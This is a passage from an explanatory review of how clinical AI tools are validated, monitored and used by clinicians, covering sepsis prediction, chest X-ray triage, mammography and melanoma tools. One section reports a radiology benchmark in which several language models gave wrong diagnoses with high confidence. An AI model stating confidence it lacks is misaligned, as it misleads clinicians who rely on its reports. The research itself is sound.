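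*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Each system had adjusted the model to its own patients. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Visits with sepsis | Flagged visits with sepsis |
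|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. But a hospital that copied another's threshold could have ended up with a very different alert. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flags were correct than at Oregon because fewer of its patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues suspect the model is better at finding sepsis that begins before a patient arrives than the more complex sepsis that develops in hospital.

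The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't back yet, so the study excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there to about 42%. This is a harsh way to judge a prediction tool, since it had almost no time to predict these cases, but emergency doctors still need to know that the score can't help with them.

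The figures also depend on whether researchers count patients or alerts. A patient may receive hundreds of scores during a stay, and an analysis by stay counts the model as right if any score crossed the threshold before sepsis began. But a doctor who receives an alert wants to know whether the patient will soon develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Another external validation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUROC of 0.86 by hospital stay but 0.62 by individual prediction.

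The reference standard also has a weakness here, because the study identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore help make its own prediction look correct. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model came into use, which suggests this effect was small. When the researchers counted only scores that came before the doctors' first orders for suspected sepsis, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

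### Testing a tool on local patients

The accuracy figures for the Singapore clinic come from a local validation by Sim, Lin and colleagues (2026), *How threshold customisation affects the performance of a multiclass X-ray AI model*. They ran the program on 816 adult chest X-rays from two primary care clinics and a hospital. Their study illustrates most of the steps such a validation needs.

A site first chooses a sample of films. Consecutive films represent ordinary work best, but few of them may be abnormal. Sim and colleagues instead selected films to cover the findings that primary care doctors often see. About half of the set, 408 films, appear to have been abnormal. A clinic where only 10% of films were abnormal would need about 4,080 consecutive films to collect that many abnormal ones.

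The test's predictive values don't apply in the clinic. At 10% prevalence, the negative predictive value would be 99% instead of 91.3%, and the positive predictive value would be 27% instead of 76.7%. Sim and colleagues also left out films with findings that the program doesn't cover, such as bone abnormalities and medical devices, so the test can't show how the program handles films from clinic patients with pacemakers or old fractures.

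The site then needs a reference standard. The radiologists who provide it should not see the tool's output, because it could sway them. If two of them read each film separately, the site learns how often experts disagree. For the Singapore project, the assurance firm Resaro compared the program with a practising radiologist and advised on the threshold, according to its own account, *Evaluating the use of AI in the deployment setting*.

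At the default threshold of 0.15, the program had a sensitivity of 87.3%. Sim and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.10, which raised sensitivity to 93.2%, but their figures imply that specificity fell from about 85% to 71.7%. In the test set, the program caught about 24 more abnormal films at the lower threshold and raised about 55 more false alarms. A site should ideally choose the threshold on one set of films and measure accuracy on another, since a threshold tends to look slightly better on the films used to choose it.

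Carnimeo and colleagues (2026) describe a tuberculosis screening programme in Manila that set its threshold partly by how many people it could refer for further tests.

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have affected a result. The 95% interval for the Singapore program's negative predictive value ran from 88.2% to 94.3%. In a clinic with the same mix of films, between 1 in 18 and 1 in 8 "normal" results could be wrong.

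Subgroups need their own counts because a large sample can contain very few diseased patients from one subgroup. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a site needs roughly 138 diseased patients in each group. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025), sensitivity for a collapsed lung at the developer's threshold was 76% in inpatients and 80% in outpatients. But the confidence interval for outpatients ran from 44.9% to 100%, which is about what a sample of five cases would give.

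Wong and colleagues checked whether the Epic model's performance differed by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance followed each group's sepsis rate, with no major departures. But only 32 Asian patients at Michigan had sepsis. A sensitivity of 60% measured on 32 patients has a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 77%, so a test of that size could easily miss a real difference.

The last step is to repeat the test, because a new software version, a new scanner or a change in the patients can make the earlier result out of date.

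### Why the Singapore program flagged so many films

With the accuracy that Sim and colleagues measured, the program should flag about 35% of films at a clinic where 10% are abnormal (9.3% of all films correctly and 25.5% wrongly). But Kuang and colleagues report that it flagged 410 of 587 films (69.8%) between 8 May and 18 July 2025. Chance can't explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is about 66% to 74%.

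The 10% share of abnormal films is only an assumption, and the clinic may have had more. The program may also have raised false alarms at a higher rate than it did in the test. The table shows combinations of the two rates that would produce 410 flags if sensitivity stayed at 93.2%.

| Films that are abnormal | Specificity needed | Flagged films that are abnormal | "Normal" films that are abnormal |
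|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 55 of 410 | 4 of 177 |
| 50% | 53% | 274 of 410 | 20 of 177 |
| 64% | 72% | 350 of 410 | 26 of 177 |

In the bottom row, the program works as well as it did in the test. For that to be true, almost two thirds of the films would have to be abnormal. That seems high for primary care, but it depends on what counts as abnormal. A radiologist may count an old scar or a slightly enlarged heart, even if it makes no difference to the patient.

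National Healthcare Group's project summary *Reducing Time to Clinical Decision (TCD) after Chest X-Ray in NHGP* (2025) lists a sensitivity of 90.9%, a specificity of 66.9% and predictive values. Together, these figures imply that about 52% of the films were abnormal. If they came from routine use, far more than 10% of the clinic's films were abnormal. But the summary doesn't specify which films it used, and its figures imply that the tool would flag only 63% of them.

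The 587 films may also not be typical of the clinic's X-rays. The clinic takes about 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month, so ten weeks should have produced at least 700. If staff sent only some films through the program, that could have raised the share that were abnormal.

Specificity could have fallen for several reasons. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* that the program gives separate scores for ten kinds of abnormality. They treated a film as normal only if its highest score was low enough. Under this rule, small error rates add up. If the ten errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 3.3% for each abnormality would flag 28% of normal films. The program also doesn't compare a film with earlier ones, so it can flag the same harmless scar at every visit. Bone abnormalities and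 devices could add false alarms that the test excluded. The installed threshold could also be wrong.

High flagging rates are common elsewhere. The tool in the NHS silent trial flagged 80% of films, with a specificity of 35%. In a hospital emergency department, software from the same maker as the Singapore program marked only 28.6% of 20,944 films as normal, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that the share of films that tools could clear without a radiologist ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across studies, mostly because of how researchers chose the films.

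The clinic can settle much of this with data it already has, because a radiologist reports every film. If radiologists reported about 350 of the 410 flagged films as abnormal, the program performed as it did in the test. If they reported only about 55 as abnormal, most of its flags were false alarms. The clinic could then run the 816 test films through the installed program, which should flag about 61% of them. If it flagged far more, the likely cause would be the software version or the threshold. If it flagged about 61%, the likely cause would be differences in the clinic's films.

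The answer also matters to doctors who send patients home on a "normal" result. About 2% of those results are wrong in the table's top row, compared with about 14% in the bottom row, where the program works exactly as tested.

### What hospitals monitor after deployment

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, and found that many hospitals had little monitoring in place. Ten of the radiologists were not monitoring their tools, mainly because many of their projects were still in early testing. The figure is therefore not a count of hospitals that neglected tools in full use. All 16 radiologists had experience of AI or an interest in it, so they may have been ahead of their colleagues. Chow and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents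 did not compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's.

The most common method was to compare the AI's results on old cases with the radiologists' reports by hand. One radiologist used language software to extract diagnoses from the reports. Others could submit cases that the tool got wrong through a folder or a QR code. Some tools had an agree-or-disagree button, but one radiologist objected that people tend to click it for errors and skip it for normal results. Counts from such a button can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many correct results went unrecorded.

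Lack of time was the most common complaint. One radiologist had done the work unpaid, and another said the vendor had not suggested any way to monitor its tool.

More recent accounts show some progress. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice since 2019 and has recently increased its monitoring of them. But *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes monitoring in general as often manual and improvised, with hospitals reacting to problems after they appear.

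A hospital can watch for some problems without knowing the correct diagnoses by tracking the share of cases that a tool flags. At the Singapore clinic, this would have shown the gap early. Small changes take longer to detect. The clinic's program handled about 57 films a week, so its weekly share could vary by about 12 percentage points in either direction by chance. The hospital also can't tell from a change in the share whether the patients or the tool changed.

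Checking a tool's results against radiologists' reports can make the tool look more accurate than it is if the radiologists see its result before they write the report, because they may then agree with it more often than they otherwise would. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could report a random selection of the films that an autonomous tool had marked normal. The selection would have to be fairly large, because even if radiologists read 300 such films and found no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%.

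A tool may also stay accurate without helping patients. One radiologist in the interviews tracked whether a chest X-ray tool got the right patients onto the lung cancer pathway sooner. Woznitza and colleagues measured this in a trial and found that moving X-rays up the queue had no significant effect on the pathway.

### Whether chatbots know when they are wrong

An LLM that suggests diagnoses usually has no alert threshold for a hospital to set, but it can output a confidence estimate with each diagnosis. If these estimates were calibrated, meaning they matched how often the diagnoses were right, a clinician could accept the high-confidence diagnoses and check the others.

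The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India uses radiology images to test whether AI performance holds. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version of the lab's exam and compared AI models with human experts. Radiologists got 83% of the cases right and the best model got about 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for a new Google model and 45% for trainees. The lab chose complex cases, so these rates don't predict accuracy on ordinary scans.

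RadLE 2.0 (2026) also measures confidence. The lab ran 16 models on its 200 cases. For each case, a model gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if correct and loses the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 and the best model scored 758.

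Under this rule, a highly confident answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score proportional to:

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

This is above zero whenever *p* is above 50%, so a model can gain points from confident answers that are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A doctor would usually want much better odds before acting on a diagnosis without checking it. If the points for lower confidence levels shrink in proportion, a model scores best by claiming full confidence above 50% and declining to answer below it. The score would then reward knowing when to decline more than calibrated confidence.

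Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on this measure, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy, close to that of the radiologists, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to hand to a human. A clinician who chose the most accurate model would therefore not have had the one best at identifying those cases. Several leading commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, so their stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking. The lab's researchers think several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. This problem was most obvious in models with freely downloadable weights and in those trained for medicine, which tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong.

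## Clinicians observed at work with diagnostic AI

Observing clinicians at work can show what they do when a tool disagrees with them, which validation studies of its accuracy can't. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe how radiologists handled such disagreements in three departments of a large US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. The researchers studied 40 radiologists and carried out 33 interviews. They observed for more than 500 hours over ten months, starting in January 2019, and took notes on over 1,000 cases. The radiologists often taught while they worked, so they explained much of their reasoning aloud.

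Each of the three departments had its own tool. All three used neural networks, had good published results and provided no explanation for their output. Radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the tool's result, so the researchers could see whether the result changed the radiologists' minds. These two steps were less separate for bone age, because the software had already entered the tool's answer in the draft report on a second screen.

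| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main images | CT scan in thin slices | Mammograms, flat and three-dimensional | One X-ray of the hand |
| Tool's output | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes on suspicious areas | An age in years and months, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
| Radiologist's doubt beforehand | High | High | Low |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the marked area closely | Glanced at it and moved on | Reread the X-ray and kept the first answer |

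In all three departments, the radiologist and the tool disagreed in most of the cases that the researchers saw.

### How lung radiologists checked a mark

A lung nodule is a small growth that may be an early cancer. On a single CT slice it looks like a white dot, but so does a blood vessel running through the slice. The radiologists searched each scan several times, first in 5 mm slices and then in 1 mm slices, and worried about missing nodules in hard-to-see places, such as behind the ribs. Then they opened the tool's result. Sometimes the tool had left out a nodule they had found, but more often it had circled places they had not flagged.

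Lebovitz and colleagues call what the radiologists did next "AI interrogation practices", meaning the ways in which experts relate an AI's claim to their own knowledge. The tool could not answer questions, so the radiologists went back to the scan. One of them, Dr T, finished his reading and then found that the tool had circled three spots he hadn't flagged. He examined each in turn. In this department, such a check could involve these steps:

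1. Zoom in on the circled spot.
2. Scroll through the neighbouring slices. A vessel continues from one slice to the next, while a nodule ends abruptly.
3. Change the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density.
4. Open earlier scans to see whether the spot is new or has grown.
5. Compare all this with the first reading, and accept the mark, reject it or revise the diagnosis.

Dr T rejected one of the three marks and added the other two to his findings. On another scan, Dr F rejected two unexpected marks because he recognised them as bits of bone that can look like nodules. He did not change his diagnosis, but he had a specific reason for rejecting each mark.

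The checks took extra time, but the radiologists thought it was well spent because the tool sometimes found nodules they had missed. When a technical fault stopped the results from loading, Dr V messaged a technician, then phoned, and worked on another case while she waited. In the end, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the tool.

The radiologists checked much less when the tool agreed with them. If neither the radiologist nor the tool had found a nodule, the radiologist felt reassured and quickly finished the report. Lebovitz and colleagues had no data on how often both missed the same nodule, so it is unclear how reliable this agreement was.

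### Dismissed marks and unexplained ages

The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on an average case. Their tool marked many areas that they had judged normal, and they usually dismissed these marks after a brief look. Dr G said she would "blow so many things off", such as normal scars and calcium deposits that had not changed for years. Dr K thought the tool "isn't helping anybody". A few colleagues saw some use for it in dense breast tissue, where small calcium deposits are hard to see, although it also marked many deposits that didn't matter.

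They ignored missing marks too. Dr I explained that if an area worried her, she could not skip a biopsy just because the tool had left it unmarked. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images of an area the tool had not marked. A week later, Dr L looked at the new images and judged the area benign. The patient might have avoided the second visit if the first radiologist had given the tool's result more weight. But nobody knew whether the tool was right, because finding out would have required following the patient's health for longer.

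Bone age measures how far a child's skeleton has matured, and doctors use it when a child's growth or puberty is late. The radiologist compares an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. Dr D judged one boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, while the AI tool put it close to 10. She checked the X-ray and the textbook again to find out why, found nothing new, and kept her answer. She and a colleague also wondered whether the tool was using the wrist bones, which they would have given less weight, but they had no way to tell.

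Ignoring the bone-age tool may have done little harm. The doctor mainly needs to know whether the child's bone age is normal, and two estimates that differ by a year can both fall within the normal range. In published tests, the tool agreed with radiologists on whether bone age was normal in over 95% of cases.

Lebovitz and colleagues call the lung department's practice "engaged augmentation" because the radiologists regularly combined the tool's results with their own knowledge. They call the practice in the other two departments "unengaged" and say that radiologists there either ignored results or accepted them without much reflection, though the cases they describe only show radiologists ignoring results. They also argue that unengaged use is close to automation. That would be true of a radiologist who accepted every result, but a radiologist who ignores every result is in effect working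 without AI.

### Why only one department engaged

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors to explain the difference between the departments: how much the tool reduces a radiologist's uncertainty, how much time she has, and what else she can check its result against. Attitudes to new technology don't explain the difference, since radiologists in all three departments were open to it. Neither does seniority, since senior and junior staff used the tools in similar ways, nor opacity, since all three tools were about equally opaque.

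Lack of time is most convincing as an explanation for the breast department. These radiologists could have zoomed in on a marked area and compared it with earlier mammograms, as they did in their own readings, but they had less than three minutes and often several marks to check. Time is a weaker explanation for the difference between the other two departments. The lung radiologists were also overworked, and Dr D did take the time to look again at the boy's hand, but she had only the same X-ray and textbook to look at.

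The task probably matters too. Finding nodules is one of the hardest parts of reading a lung scan, and a circle on the scan helps with that. For breast radiologists, the harder part was deciding whether an abnormality was malignant, and an unexplained mark gave them little help. The bone-age radiologists had been fairly sure of their answers until the tool disagreed.

The form of the output also made some results easier to check than others. A radiologist can examine the place marked by a circle, but a result like "11 years 8 months" doesn't show where to look. The developers of the bone-age algorithm could produce a map of the areas that influenced its answer, but Urbanside's version didn't include this map, which might have settled the argument about the wrist bones.

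The study can't separate these causes, because the departments differed in task, images, workload and tool. A simpler explanation is that the tools may also have differed in accuracy on Urbanside's patients. If the lung tool's extra marks were often real nodules and the breast tool's were nearly all false alarms, both departments were behaving sensibly. The tools' published accuracy can't show whether this was the case.

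Interviews about chest X-rays suggest that radiologists can check an AI result even when they have only a flat image. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, several radiologists said they read the film, form a view, open the AI's result and then return to the film to check any differences. This is close to what the lung radiologists did at Urbanside, but nobody watched the interviewed radiologists do it.

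### A chest CT tool before and after its introduction

Radiologists at a large public referral hospital in Brisbane also used AI on chest CT scans, which makes the hospital a useful comparison. In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) followed the introduction of a commercial tool there. They held 16 interviews in the year before the tool arrived, 9 during an eight-week rollout and 18 in the year afterwards, with consultants, radiologists in training and radiographers (the staff who take the images). Only nine people took part at more than one stage, so changes between stages partly reflect differences in who was interviewed. The researchers did not observe anyone at work.

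Before the rollout, staff hoped the tool would save time, and one trainee thought it would be "almost negligent" not to look at its results. It then produced many extra images and false alarms. One trainee called its method "a splatter approach", and a consultant complained that it had circled faeces in the bowel. Staff received little training, and some radiographers never learned that the tool was in use.

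A year later, some clinicians were using the tool as a safety check. One consultant searched for nodules himself and then compared his list with the tool's. Another used it to notice possible problems, but went back to the ordinary scan to diagnose them because the tool's display hid some details. A third usually wrote the report first and rarely changed it after seeing the result. Others ignored the tool, and one of them objected that he would have to verify "each little dot". Naicker and colleagues write that its role had shifted from an active aid to an "optional background reference", but they don't count how many clinicians used it in each way.

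The interviews raised an average of 3.5 barriers each before the rollout, 6.1 during it and 4.6 afterwards, while advantages rose from 1.1 to 1.6 and then 1.8. On this rough measure, the rollout was the worst period and things improved somewhat afterwards. The total number of barriers rose from 56 before the rollout to 82 in the final stage, but the number of interviews also changed, so the totals alone don't show that dissatisfaction grew.

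The Brisbane radiologists had the same kind of detailed scans as the lung department at Urbanside, and many of the same ways to check a mark, yet they used the tool inconsistently. Good images may make checking possible, but radiologists also need to expect that enough marks will be worth checking. False alarms and a poor introduction had given the Brisbane radiologists reasons to doubt this.

### Telling selection from habit

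When a radiologist dismisses a mark at a glance, an observer cannot tell whether the radiologist has good evidence that this kind of mark is wrong or has stopped paying attention to the tool.

A reader study in Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, has the correct answers that the Urbanside study lacked. Consultants and an AI tool disagreed on 319 readings, and the AI was right on 174 of them. In 236 of the 319, the AI had flagged a mammogram that the consultant had cleared, and the flag was correct 157 times (67%).

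The test contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. If cancers were 20 times rarer relative to healthy cases, about 9% of these flags would be correct. A radiologist who habitually ignored every flag would then be right 91% of the time. One who checked every flag and made no mistakes would also dismiss 91% of them, but she would catch the cancers in the other 9%. In large datasets of overrides, too, a high dismissal rate is consistent with either radiologist.

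Radiologists may have better grounds for dismissing results from other tools. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. In 86 instances, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. Counting only cases where most of the radiologists opposed the AI probably overstates their accuracy, because it excludes errors made by a single radiologist. Even so, a policy of overruling the AI that would miss cancers in the Singapore test could be sensible here.

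One way to tell whether a clinician dismisses an AI tool's marks selectively or out of habit is to ask what would change their mind. Dr Z dismissed some marks on a mammogram because she had seen the same mass in images from a couple of years before. She would presumably have looked again if the mass had grown. Dr K, in the same department, thought the tool helped nobody. That opinion applied to every mark, so no feature of a particular image could change it.

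Dr I refuses to cancel a biopsy on the grounds that the AI left no mark. This can also be a good choice about when to rely on the tool, if the risk threshold for a biopsy is so low that a missing mark can't bring the patient's risk below it.

The breast radiologists based their low opinion of the tool on years of experience, which is some evidence, but one-sided. They saw many marks on tissue they thought normal, but a radiologist who dismisses a mark may never learn that the patient later developed cancer there. The vendor had also updated the tool several times over those years, so an opinion formed on an early version could have been out of date.

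A similar question arises in Brisbane, where users still distrusted the tool after some of its technical faults were fixed. Naicker and colleagues think the bad start had a lasting effect. They also report that users still complained about accuracy a year later, so some of those who kept ignoring the tool may have been right. Neither study compared the dismissed marks with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

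### Following a flag despite doubts

Clinicians can also follow a tool without believing it. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, interviewed staff at five hospital sites that were using AI to move suspicious chest X-rays up the queue. According to the researchers, radiographers who report X-rays as well as taking them tended to go along with the tool when it flagged an abnormality, even if they suspected a false alarm, because they were accountable for the report.

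The radiographers had doubts but decided that following the flag was safer. In the report, however, this would look like agreement with the AI. One senior radiographer expected that such caution could lead to more CT scans. At Urbanside, Dr E drew the opposite lesson from her own accountability, asking how a radiologist who remained responsible for the diagnosis could trust a machine that much.

Stavropoulou and colleagues give no figure for how often radiographers followed flags they doubted, and acknowledge that they relied on interviews instead of watching people work. The Urbanside researchers did watch people work, but only in one well-resourced hospital and with tools now at least seven years old. Newer tools may produce fewer false alarms or explain more of their results, and either could change how radiologists respond.

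### When a rejected prediction still changes care

A clinician who rejects a tool's result may still act differently because of it. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues, 2025), a review led from Delft University of Technology, covers 21 qualitative studies of clinicians using AI. It includes tools that use data such as blood results and vital signs, but not tools that read images. Only eight of the studies involved a tool in clinical use, and most of the others tested one on example cases.

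In some studies, clinicians ignored a prediction completely because it seemed illogical, differed too much from their own assessment or left out something important about the patient. In others, they disagreed with the prediction but still consulted a colleague, ordered a test, examined the patient or went back through the health record. A senior doctor using a diabetes tool said that disagreeing with its recommendation made him look for history the tool didn't have and explain his own decision more fully.

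Parsons and colleagues use these cases to challenge an assumption in World Health Organization guidance that a tool adds little value if clinicians disregard its results. A record of only the prediction and the final decision would show an override but miss the second look in between. But the review relies mainly on what clinicians told researchers, and it doesn't show how often a second look corrected a mistake or led to an unnecessary test.

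These follow-up steps are especially important for risk scores, which come with no image to check. In one of the reviewed studies, a nurse described emergency doctors who didn't want to treat patients flagged by a sepsis tool because the patients' vital signs looked stable. The tool was meant to warn doctors before those signs got worse. A doctor who checks an early warning only against the patient's current condition will therefore tend to reject the warnings that come early enough to be useful.

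Some clinicians in that study dealt with disagreement by ordering tests or monitoring the patient more closely to gather more evidence. This is a reasonable alternative to immediately accepting or rejecting an uncertain warning, but it can be expensive when most warnings are false, as they are with the updated Epic model.

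## What clinicians say in interviews and surveys

In interviews, researchers can ask radiologists why they dismissed a tool's mark instead of guessing the reason from observation. Clinicians' answers show what evidence they want from a tool and whom they expect to catch its mistakes.

### Doctors at the Singapore clinic

The Singapore doctors had used the chest X-ray program on real patients, so they could answer from experience. Kuang and colleagues approached 20 of the 31 doctors who had used it at least once. The 20 varied in age, gender and seniority, and all agreed to take part. Ten gave individual interviews and ten joined two focus groups, between March and November 2025. A physician conducted the sessions at the clinic, and a researcher who had overseen the program's introduction attended two of them. Some doctors may have softened their criticism as a result.

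One doctor wanted the program to have "the same standards applied to it as any investigation". She asked for its sensitivity and specificity, and what reference standard it had been tested against. Another had heard at a briefing that sensitivity was high, which reassured her that a "normal" result was probably right. But the probability that a normal result is right is the negative predictive value, which can't be calculated from sensitivity alone.

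Many doctors assumed that someone had validated the program properly. Several trusted it more because a public institution had introduced it. The clinic had run a local validation, but these doctors would have felt just as reassured without one.

Many of the doctors found the program most useful for normal films, because they could send those patients home sooner. Radiologists at Singapore's public clinics usually report a chest X-ray in about an hour, though one doctor recalled waits of two or three hours on busy days. The doctors also used "normal" results more readily, perhaps partly because questioning them took more effort. Under the program, radiologists report "abnormal" films the same day but may not report "normal" ones until the next. A doctor who doubts a "normal" result therefore has to request an early report instead of just waiting for it.

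Doctors varied more in how they responded to "abnormal" results. Some acted on a flag that confirmed what they could already see, such as an obvious white patch in a patient with suspected pneumonia. Others preferred to wait for the radiologist because the program flagged too much. The heat map helped when it highlighted a single area, but one doctor said he couldn't make a decision when the whole map lit up. Another pointed out that the program would still flag a pneumonia that was clearing, because it doesn't compare the film with earlier ones. These doctors distinguished between kinds of flag, which is closer to relying on the program selectively than to complaining about false alarms in general.

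Radiologists still report every film. A vetting doctor reads the reports that arrive the next day, and the clinic can call a patient back if the program and the first doctor both missed something. Doctors described this as a safety net they did not want to lose, partly because without it they would carry all the liability. But it only protects patients from errors that can wait a day. That is usually true of a missed small shadow that might be an early cancer, but it may not be true of a missed collapsed lung.

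Colleagues influenced the doctors too. One admitted to a "herd effect", meaning that she might stop using the program if others did. Another had heard that the program had detected a collapsed lung. A third objected that a widely used tool isn't necessarily correct. She is right, and a single success story is also poor evidence, because doctors are less likely to hear about the films on which the program made no difference.

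Some doctors had little reason to form a view. One saw more than 40 patients a day but ordered perhaps two chest X-rays, and others found the usual wait for a report acceptable.

### What clinicians want to know about a tool

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews in the Netherlands with 8 of 26 invited clinicians and 8 of 11 invited experts who develop AI for health care or help to introduce it. All the clinicians worked in academic or specialist centres, and most of their experience was with models that predict a patient's outcome.

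The clinicians wanted to compare their patient with the patients in a model's training data. One asked whether a model trained only on cancers at stage N1 (limited spread to the lymph nodes) would suit a patient at stage N2. Another wanted to know whom the developers had left out, such as pregnant women. As an example of what can go wrong, Mingels cites the INFLUENCE tool, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will return after a patient completes curative treatment. When researchers used it to guide the choice of first treatment instead, its recommendations were inadequate.

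A match with the training data is only a rough guide and can't replace validation on new patients. To judge how good the model was, one clinician wanted to know how many patients it was trained on, but that number is even weaker evidence.

The clinicians also found the area under the curve too abstract. One said a model with a value of 0.88 could still be a poor choice if its balance of sensitivity and specificity didn't suit the clinical question. They wanted to know when a result was "good enough" to act on. A developer can't answer that with a single accuracy figure, because the treatment threshold varies between patients.

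Some of the AI experts proposed software that withholds predictions for patients outside the model's scope. The clinicians were divided on this. One argued that a 72-year-old can be fitter than someone in their sixties, so a doctor should decide whether an age limit applies. The doctor may well be right about the patient's fitness, but that doesn't show how accurate the model is at that age. The clinicians also disagreed about pop-up warnings, since busy doctors may stop reading them.

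Developers need clinical help to write good warnings. Several AI experts said they lacked the clinical background to judge which limitations mattered. Many of the clinicians said they or their colleagues had no time to read about a model. They liked the first page of a short summary called Model Facts best of three formats for describing a model, but it left out information about the training data that they had said was essential.

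### When melanoma clinicians look at the result

*Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, 2025) describes interviews about detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The 30 participants were 17 dermatologists, 6 general practitioners and 7 melanographers, who photograph and screen patients' skin. Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had used AI imaging systems in their work or in research. The researchers recruited participants mostly through their own professional contacts.

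The participants described four ways to use AI: as one piece of information among many, as a check on a decision already made, as a second opinion when still unsure, and as a guide before deciding. Experienced clinicians often preferred to use it as a check. One general practitioner and their colleagues deliberately examined every patient with a dermatoscope (a skin magnifier) before running any AI analysis. A dermatologist warned that anyone who runs the AI first won't find out what they would have thought on their own.

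An AI check can change a decision only if the clinician gives it some weight. One dermatologist said they would remove a lesion that still looked suspicious even if the AI classified it as benign. Others hoped that a second opinion might spare patients unnecessary surgery, but that can happen only if clinicians sometimes accept a "benign" result in a doubtful case.

Several participants liked having the AI agree with them. A melanographer called the AI "a reassuring little friend in clinic". One dermatologist said that it changed nothing except confidence, which would mean it made that dermatologist more confident in wrong decisions as well as right ones.

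### A working rule for responsible use

Taken together, these interviews suggest a six-step rule for using AI responsibly, although no single interview contains a complete one. Clinicians described some of the steps, and the others are inferences from their concerns and working arrangements.

| Step | Reported or inferred |
|---|---|
| Ask for the evidence you would expect of any diagnostic test | Reported in the Singapore and Dutch interviews |
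| Use the tool only for patients and findings on which it has proved accurate | Partly inferred. Dutch clinicians wanted to compare patients with the training data, and Singapore doctors doubted certain kinds of flag |
| Form your own view before looking at the result | Reported by melanoma clinicians, some of whom did this routinely |
| Act on the tool alone only where someone can still catch an error | Inferred. Singapore doctors accepted the program because radiologists still read every film, but they also looked at the films themselves |
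| Take disagreements to someone with more expertise, or get another test | Partly inferred. Singapore doctors could request an early report, and some melanoma clinicians consulted colleagues |
| Change how you use the tool when an audit shows where it fails | Inferred. A Singapore doctor wanted continual audits, and this step adds that doctors should act on the results |

The rule is demanding even in theory, because a family doctor with 40 patients a day can't evaluate the evidence behind every tool. The clinic or hospital has to do much of the first, second and last steps. Relying on the institution makes sense if it has done that work and tells doctors the results. If it hasn't, doctors' confidence in it keeps them from noticing what is missing.

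The fourth step also depends on someone else continuing to check. If a clinic stopped sending "normal" films to radiologists, a doctor following the rule would have to stop acting on those results alone, even if the program's accuracy had not changed.

### Why agreement is a poor guide to disagreement

A Singapore doctor found the program credible because it matched what he and his colleagues expected. In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 80 people about mental health tools that use data from phones and wearable devices to infer a person's mood or behaviour. The interviewees included 20 clinicians, along with developers, adolescents and the adolescents' caregivers. Many similarly said they would trust a tool more if its output matched their own impressions or other sources they already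 trusted.

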